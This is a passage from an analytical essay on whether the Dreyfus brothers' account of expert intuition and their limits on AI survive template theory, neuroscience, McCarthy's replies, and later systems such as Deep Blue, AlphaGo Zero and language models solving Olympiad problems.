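Lane and Gobet were replying to Linhares and Freitas (2010), who argued in *Questioning Chase and Simon's (1973) "Perception in Chess"* that chess is a game of abstractions such as pressure, open lines and tightness of defence. CHREST stores pieces on particular squares, so it should miss similarities based on these abstractions. Linhares and Brum (2007) had found in *Understanding Our Understanding of Strategic Scenarios* that players can see a strong similarity between positions that look very different. Linhares and Freitas also reported that experts shown a position with every piece shifted by the same amount called it "the very same position".

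Gobet is an international master, and according to the reply, any master worth the name "cringes when reading this". When Lane and Gobet shift the pieces in the same position down and to the left, a win becomes a draw because the black king no longer has a legal move. Another example is a checkmate that traps the king behind its own pieces, which works only in the corners because the king can escape anywhere else.

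They add that players remember positions less well when experimenters swap quarters of the board or mirror the whole board. In another experiment, players who had learned the corner checkmate failed to recognise its mirror image, though they were novices. These results suggest that memory records particular squares. But Lane and Gobet concede that a player who knows that a pawn on d4 can take a knight on e5 should also recognise the same capture one column over, and that CHREST's way of storing squares prevents it from generalising naturally. They think small changes to the program would solve this but do not describe them.

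The Dreyfus brothers could welcome the criticism that CHREST is too literal, but it does little to support their own view. This is because, in Linhares's account, players see the functional relations between pieces, and an analyst can name these relations as parts of the position.

### Wholes in the brain

Gobet and Chassy also cited neuroscience studies of how people perceive faces and words as evidence that perception proceeds in sequence through specialised parts of the brain. More recent work on chess players makes this argument look weaker. In *Fusiform Face Area in Chess Expertise* (2013), Bilalić scanned twelve experts and fourteen novices as they looked at faces, single chess pieces and full positions. The fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces, was more active in experts than in novices when they saw full positions, but not when they saw single pieces.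 A second study, with eight people in each group, found no difference for pairs of pieces. The samples were small, and the difference for full positions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039). An earlier study by Bilalić's team, summarised in MindBlog's *Our brain's fusiform "face" area is about holistic processing* (2011), had also concluded that the area helps experts to process positions holistically.

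Another research group agrees about the behaviour but not about the brain region. Neuroscience News' *Chess Experts Help Researchers Understand How We See the World* describes a test in which only experts let the part of a chess board they were supposed to ignore influence their judgement of the rest, an effect typical of face perception. In the group's scans, however, the usual face areas responded only weakly to chess boards.

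The Dreyfus brothers were therefore right that experts see a chess position as more than a collection of pieces, but this does not mean that the position cannot be analysed into parts. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, explains holistic processing as perceiving something with several parts as a single unit, which is also what happens when CHREST recognises a template. The dispute is over whether the brain identifies the parts first. Bilalić's scans could hardly settle this, because the scanner recorded one image every two seconds, and within that time CHREST has already assembled much of a position from chunks. Bilalić himself attributes the experts' perception to the knowledge structures that Gobet and Simon proposed.

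Other results from Bilalić fit less well with the idea that experts differ from novices only in what they have stored. In *Expertise modulates the neural basis of context dependent recognition*, Bilalić, Turella and colleagues (2012) found that experts use the same brain regions as novices plus additional ones, and called expert processing "qualitatively different". In *The Double Take of Expertise*, Bilalić argues that experts recognise an object, recall its function and relate it to another object at the same time, whereas novices do these things one after another. This is closer to the Dreyfus view that experts differ from novices in kind, although Bilalić still describes expert processing in terms of parts, namely objects, functions and relations.

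### Nurses and their intuitions

The dispute has practical consequences in nursing, where Patricia Benner's *From Novice to Expert* (1984) made the five-stage model influential. Gobet and Chassy's *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing* credits her with drawing attention to emotion and to learning on the ward, but finds her evidence weak. A later study by Benner and colleagues assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' opinions, neither of which reliably indicates expertise. Interviews also cannot show how often nurses' intuitions are wrong. Some of the skills on Benner's list, such as giving a rationale for a procedure, require knowledge that a nurse can put into words.

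In Gobet and Chassy's alternative, a nurse recognises a pattern in a patient's condition, and the pattern brings an action to mind. They accept that this link is a small rule, but it differs from the textbook rule because experience has added details such as the exact shade of the patient's skin and the right moment to intervene. The nurse is not aware of the process that retrieves the rule, which leaves the Dreyfus case against expert systems largely intact.

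The original template theory did not account for the emotional involvement that Stuart Dreyfus and Benner emphasise. Gobet and Chassy propose that chunks become associated with emotional responses during practice, so that recognising a dangerous pattern also produces a feeling of alarm. This is a reasonable guess about why a nurse senses that something is wrong, but they did not build it into CHREST. They also did not simulate nursing, and they admit that a theory developed from chess may not suit work in which human relations matter much more. *Chunks, Schemata, and Retrieval Structures* (2015) lists later uses of CHREST in reasoning with diagrams, categorisation and learning without instruction, none of which tests the proposal about emotion.

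The two theories also lead to different advice for teachers. Benner would teach analytical methods to beginners and then rely on experience with patients, since she considers it impractical to teach expertise in formal courses. Gobet and Chassy would keep teaching analysis to experts. They also think teachers can break an expert's understanding of a patient into components and teach these step by step, with enough variety for students to form templates.

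## Have AI researchers and later machines refuted the argument?

Template theory challenges the brothers' account of experts, whereas AI researchers mostly challenged their conclusion about computers. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote two notes on the brothers' views in April 1986. One answered them together with two other critics of AI, the computer scientist Terry Winograd and the philosopher John Searle. The other replied to the brothers' essay on common sense, such as a child's knowledge of how liquids and solids behave. McCarthy had proposed in 1958 that a program should hold such knowledge as sentences of mathematical logic and deduce from them what to do. The brothers thought this might be impossible. They suggested that after years of play a child may simply have a stock of typical cases and responses, and that there may be no theory simpler than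 a list of them.

McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Dreyfus's*, agreed that the problem was unsolved but wrote that "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable". Researchers had formulated it in the 1950s and developed one of the main tools for it, non-monotonic reasoning, only in the late 1970s. In non-monotonic reasoning, a program draws a conclusion by default and withdraws it if new information conflicts with it. McCarthy is right, but the Dreyfus brothers had written only that the problem "just may be" insoluble.

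McCarthy's other objection is more serious. The brothers held that people see directly that two patterns are similar, while a computer has to list the features of each and compare the lists. McCarthy replied that we can observe very little of what our own brains do, so failing to notice any steps does not prove that there are none. Stuart had admitted this in 1981. Stuart Dreyfus (2010), in *Neuroscience and operations research*, went further and wrote that the book had "no convincing refutation" of the belief that experts reason unconsciously. The objection does not defeat the case against expert systems, but it means the brothers cannot conclude that a program is unable to carry out steps that experts are unaware of.

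In *The rationalist approach to AI*, McCarthy (1986) complained that the critics claimed to have proved that logic would fail, when "their proofs are merely appeals to intuition". He also admitted that he had expected faster progress and that Hubert's puzzles had helped him. Hubert had argued that people, unlike programs, can tolerate ambiguity. McCarthy imagined a law against attempting to bribe a public official, and a defendant who offers $5,000 to a man he takes for the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles. The governor never signed the man's commission, so he was not an official. McCarthy argued that whoever enters the law into a computer need not foresee this case if the program assumes that the law is unambiguous until someone points out an ambiguity. This would let the program handle ordinary cases, but it doesn't explain how to decide the strange one.

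### Programs that search

Gobet and Chassy think events have refuted claim (b), that heuristic search cannot reach expert level in complex domains. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and the program Logistello beat the world Othello champion. Both relied on look-ahead search and had no holistic understanding of positions. In December 2006 Deep Fritz, running on a standard PC, beat the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Grandmasters commenting on the last game thought some of the program's manoeuvres were naive and only later saw their strategic point. Even in the endgame of king and queen against king and rook, which textbooks treat as elementary, world-class grandmasters needed on average four times as many moves as perfect play requires.

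This evidence counts more against Hubert than against Stuart. According to *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* (White, 2019), Hubert argued in 1965 that the significance of a chess piece depends on the other pieces and on possible future positions. To escape this circularity, he said, a heuristic program must fix some of these values in advance, and its limits then "become a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". Deep Blue did have to fix such values, but it still won. Hubert, who had lost to a chess program in the 1960s, protested that he had never said a computer would never play chess. Stuart had already accepted in 1981 that brute force works in chess, so Deep Blue's win did not contradict his view.

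A defender can correctly reply that these programs do not play as people do, since Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. This reply defends the five-stage model as a description of people, but not claim (b), which is about how well a program can perform.

Deep Blue is also a problem for the brothers' 1984 claim that no program using experts' rules would ever surpass those experts, because a grandmaster had helped its programmers tune how it evaluated positions. The brothers would have to narrow the claim to say that no program can surpass experts by using *only* their rules, which their argument against expert systems assumes anyway.

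Claim (b) lasted longer in Go, where a player has many more possible moves than in chess and programmers found it very hard to write rules for judging a position. Programs stayed below the best professionals until 2016, when AlphaGo combined search with neural networks. Nielsen argued in *Is AlphaGo Really Such a Big Deal?* that AlphaGo captured elements of human intuition, whereas Deep Blue's technology had proved useful for chess and little else. So perhaps Hubert was right that Go requires something like intuition, but a machine could have it.

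### The brothers on machines that learn

The brothers changed their minds about such machines more than once. The 1986 edition of *Mind over Machine* suggested that the brain stores past situations and finds one similar to the present one. In *System 0*, Stuart Dreyfus (2014) conceded that this was close to Simon's pattern recognition, except that the brothers required the match to be holistic. By the 1988 paperback they had learned that a neural network could map a whole situation directly to a response, and they replaced "pattern recognition" with "discrimination and association". In 2000 the publisher mistakenly reprinted the 1986 text and did not correct this until 2010, so some later readers read a theory the brothers had abandoned.

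Neural networks appealed to the Dreyfus brothers because the programmer writes exact rules for adjusting the connections between simulated neurons, but none for the task. Dreyfus and Dreyfus explained in 1992 that the network organises itself from examples "without the model builder providing any rules derived from a theory of the domain". Their argument is therefore consistent with a neural network running on an ordinary computer and following formal rules in that sense.

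Dreyfus and Dreyfus mainly doubted that neural networks would generalise as their designers intended. In their 1988 essay *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, they pointed out that any set of examples fits more than one pattern, just as a number sequence in an intelligence test has more than one possible continuation. A network that gives a strange answer may have learned a pattern its designer did not have in mind. The designer can build the network so that it cannot learn unwanted patterns, but then the common sense is the designer's, and the network may fail in a new context. The brothers concluded that neural networks "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail". Four years later Hubert, writing alone, thought this "likely". He also saw serious problems with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions work by trial and error, guided by rewards.

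Stuart came to the opposite view of reinforcement learning. By 2004 he was more optimistic about it, and in 2010 he wrote that it "seems to explain what my brother and I called intuitive expertise". The method suited him, since it draws on the mathematics of dynamic programming, his own field. It has two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts the total reward still to come. After each step, the program calculates an error:

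error = reward received + critic's value for the new situation − critic's value for the old situation

Suppose the critic in a backgammon program gives a position a 50% chance of winning, and the figure is 60% after the program's move and the opponent's reply. There is no reward until the game ends, so the error is 0 + 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10. The program slightly raises its value for the old position and becomes more likely to make the same move there again. A negative error has the reverse effect. Over many games, the final results change the values of much earlier positions, and the program needs no rules from an expert or library of past games.

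Stuart cited a program by Gerald Tesauro that learned this way, playing against itself until it matched the world's best backgammon players. He also thought the brain does something similar, with dopamine carrying the reward signal. Patients with amnesia can learn to read mirror-reversed text without remembering the practice sessions, which suggests that such skills don't depend on memory for facts and events. In another study, people spent fifteen weeks learning a simplified form of Japanese chess, and brain areas associated with skill learning became more active when they chose moves quickly. But fifteen weeks is too short to become an expert, and neither result shows that the brain uses this particular algorithm.

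If Stuart's later theory is right, claim (c), that no machine can reach expert level, becomes very hard to defend, because the theory explains human intuition by a procedure that engineers invented for computers. He did say that this procedure explains skill only partly, because it assumes a fixed "perspective", meaning a goal together with a sense of what matters. A baseball outfielder who realises that he can't catch the ball, for example, suddenly has to attend to the wall and the runners. Stuart knew of no detailed account of how the brain combines such shifts in perspective with learned actions, but he gave no reason to think that machines could never do the same.

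He seems to have said little about later game-playing programs. The 2018 reply by Dreyfus and Rousse does not mention AlphaGo. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus 2021) does not mention it either, although it uses Go as an example of a game with so many positions that experts must sometimes deliberate.

### Learned play, with and without search

AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is the clearest test of what a machine can do without experts' rules. Chokshi, Chen and Sinofsky (2017), in *Revenge of the Algorithms (Over Data)… Go! No?*, quote its developers' description of a program that learned "without human data, guidance, or domain knowledge beyond game rules". Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report an Elo rating of 5,185 for it, against 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol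 in 2016. This supports the brothers' doubts about hand-written rules but counts equally against any limit on machines as such, since a program with no human advice surpassed both human players and programs that had learned from them.

Silver and colleagues also tested the neural network without letting it look ahead. Its rating fell to 3,055, close to that of the first AlphaGo, which had used search to beat the European champion. So recognition alone was enough for professional strength, which fits Stuart's view that calculation is not crucial to expert performance. But search added 2,130 points. By the standard rating formula, the full program would lose about one game in 200,000 to its own network. These results seem to support Gobet's view that experts need both recognition and search more than the brothers' emphasis on intuition.

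*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained on ten million chess games. It reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against human players on the website Lichess. It played far better than CHUMP, Gobet and Jansen's program that chose moves by recognising patterns. However, the network had learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a powerful chess program that searches through possible moves. Its quick answers therefore drew on the results of earlier calculation, much as Simon thought a master's intuition does.

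A network that doesn't search may also look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero's network on difficult puzzles. They could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy, and interfering with the activity on the squares of future moves made its choice of the present move much worse. This doesn't directly show anything about human players, but it illustrates McCarthy's point that a response can seem direct and still depend on hidden steps.

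It is harder to say whether learned skill is holistic. The Decoder describes research on AlphaZero, a related program that learned chess without human games. The researchers used linear probes, which are simple formulas for detecting a concept in a network's internal activity, and found signs of familiar ideas such as king safety and material advantage. This is awkward for Hubert Dreyfus's claim in *A Phenomenology of Skill Acquisition* that skilled action can be explained without any representations in the mind or brain.

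The brothers partly anticipated this in 1988. They accepted that one can always describe a trained network in terms of features, but thought that most of these features would have no human name and that some would change as soon as the network learned another example. AlphaZero's concepts suggest that at least some features are more recognisable than the brothers expected. But a network in which a probe finds the concept of king safety may also depend on much that nobody can name, so the result does not establish that its skill consists of recognisable concepts.

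### Beyond games

Games have fixed rules and clear results, so claim (c) needs a broader test. In July 2025 language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school pupils. That was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and required complete proofs, which the models wrote in ordinary language rather than the mathematical logic that McCarthy had favoured. People need years of practice and a good sense of which approach to try to solve such problems, so this is the kind of skill that the five-stage model describes. It is no longer plausible that machines cannot reach expert level in it.

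Stuart could still distinguish mathematics from management or nursing. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can often check it, whereas a manager may never learn whether another decision would have been better. His own theory gives this distinction some support, because reinforcement learning requires feedback on the quality of each performance. But people need that feedback too, so the theory implies that where it is missing, human intuition will also be unreliable and people will have no special advantage over machines.

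Bodily skill is a better case for the brothers, who suspected that a machine would need something like a human body to generalise as people do. In 2023 Google DeepMind tested RT-2, a robot-controlling model that learned from images and text on the web as well as from recordings of robots. With objects, backgrounds and surroundings missing from the recordings, it succeeded in 62% of attempts, against 32% for its predecessor, RT-1. The tasks were simple, such as picking up or moving an object, so this was hardly expert performance. Still, the improvement came largely from what the model had learned on the web, not from a more human body. McCarthy's warning about unsolved problems applies to what it could not yet do.

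### Refuted or vindicated?

People who think Dreyfus (usually Hubert) has been vindicated give different reasons, and some point to the failings of AI. Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* explains the appeal of citing a philosopher who in 1965 foresaw the field's difficulties and suffered professionally for it. It also mentions the detailed rebuttal that the AI researcher Seymour Papert published in 1968. Hubert was certainly right that the predictions of the 1960s were far too optimistic, but this case for his vindication is out of date as a judgement on what machines can do now.

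Others argue that AI succeeded because it gave up the approach that Hubert attacked. In the London Review of Books (2016), Paul Taylor gives the example "the girl caught the butterfly with a net". Readers don't notice that the net could belong to the butterfly, because they interpret the words by association rather than by logical inference from known facts. Taylor compares this with programs that learn to interpret data without being given an explicit representation by the programmer. Hsu (2020), in *AI and Play, Part 2*, calls AlphaGo one of the most influential demonstrations that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on examples or experience, is better than the older symbolic AI. This is a strong argument for claim (a), that systems built on experts' stated rules cannot reach expert level.

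Physics World gives Hubert more credit, stating that researchers developed later conceptions of AI partly "by incorporating elements of Dreyfus's initial critique". This may be true of some work in robotics, but it is doubtful for neural networks. The brothers themselves wrote that Frank Rosenblatt was training neural networks in the 1950s, before Hubert published his critique. They defended Rosenblatt in their 1988 essay, but they did not predict that his approach would succeed. They also wrote that many researchers had already turned to neural networks.

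The case for refutation relies on Hubert's 1965 paper, which, in White's summary, claimed that machines could not in principle solve "non-formal" problems, such as recognising distorted patterns and understanding language in context. Schuering and Schmid revisit his critique in *What Can Computers Do Now?* and observe that deep learning has exceeded even optimistic forecasts and can handle image and text tasks at human level. Hubert was wrong if he meant all machines, but neural networks are not a counterexample if he meant only programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In that case, however, his argument never set a limit on AI in general. Stuart's case against expert systems was narrower from the start, and deep learning does not refute it.

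Stuart's co-author Rousse has since moved the discussion from performance to responsibility. In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) accept that AI now lets novices produce expert-level work without the usual years of learning. They compare the five-stage model to a ladder and AI to an elevator, whose passengers may not know what to do when they step out. In their view, people must still guide and check the work and answer for its failures, "in ways no algorithm can automate". They also write that such judgement "should not be turned over to the machines". This second claim is more defensible, because a society can decide to hold people responsible even for work that a machine does better, whereas the first claim implies a prediction that machines will never judge such work as well as an expert. Rousse and Scapini themselves ask whether human judgement will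 play an ever smaller role.
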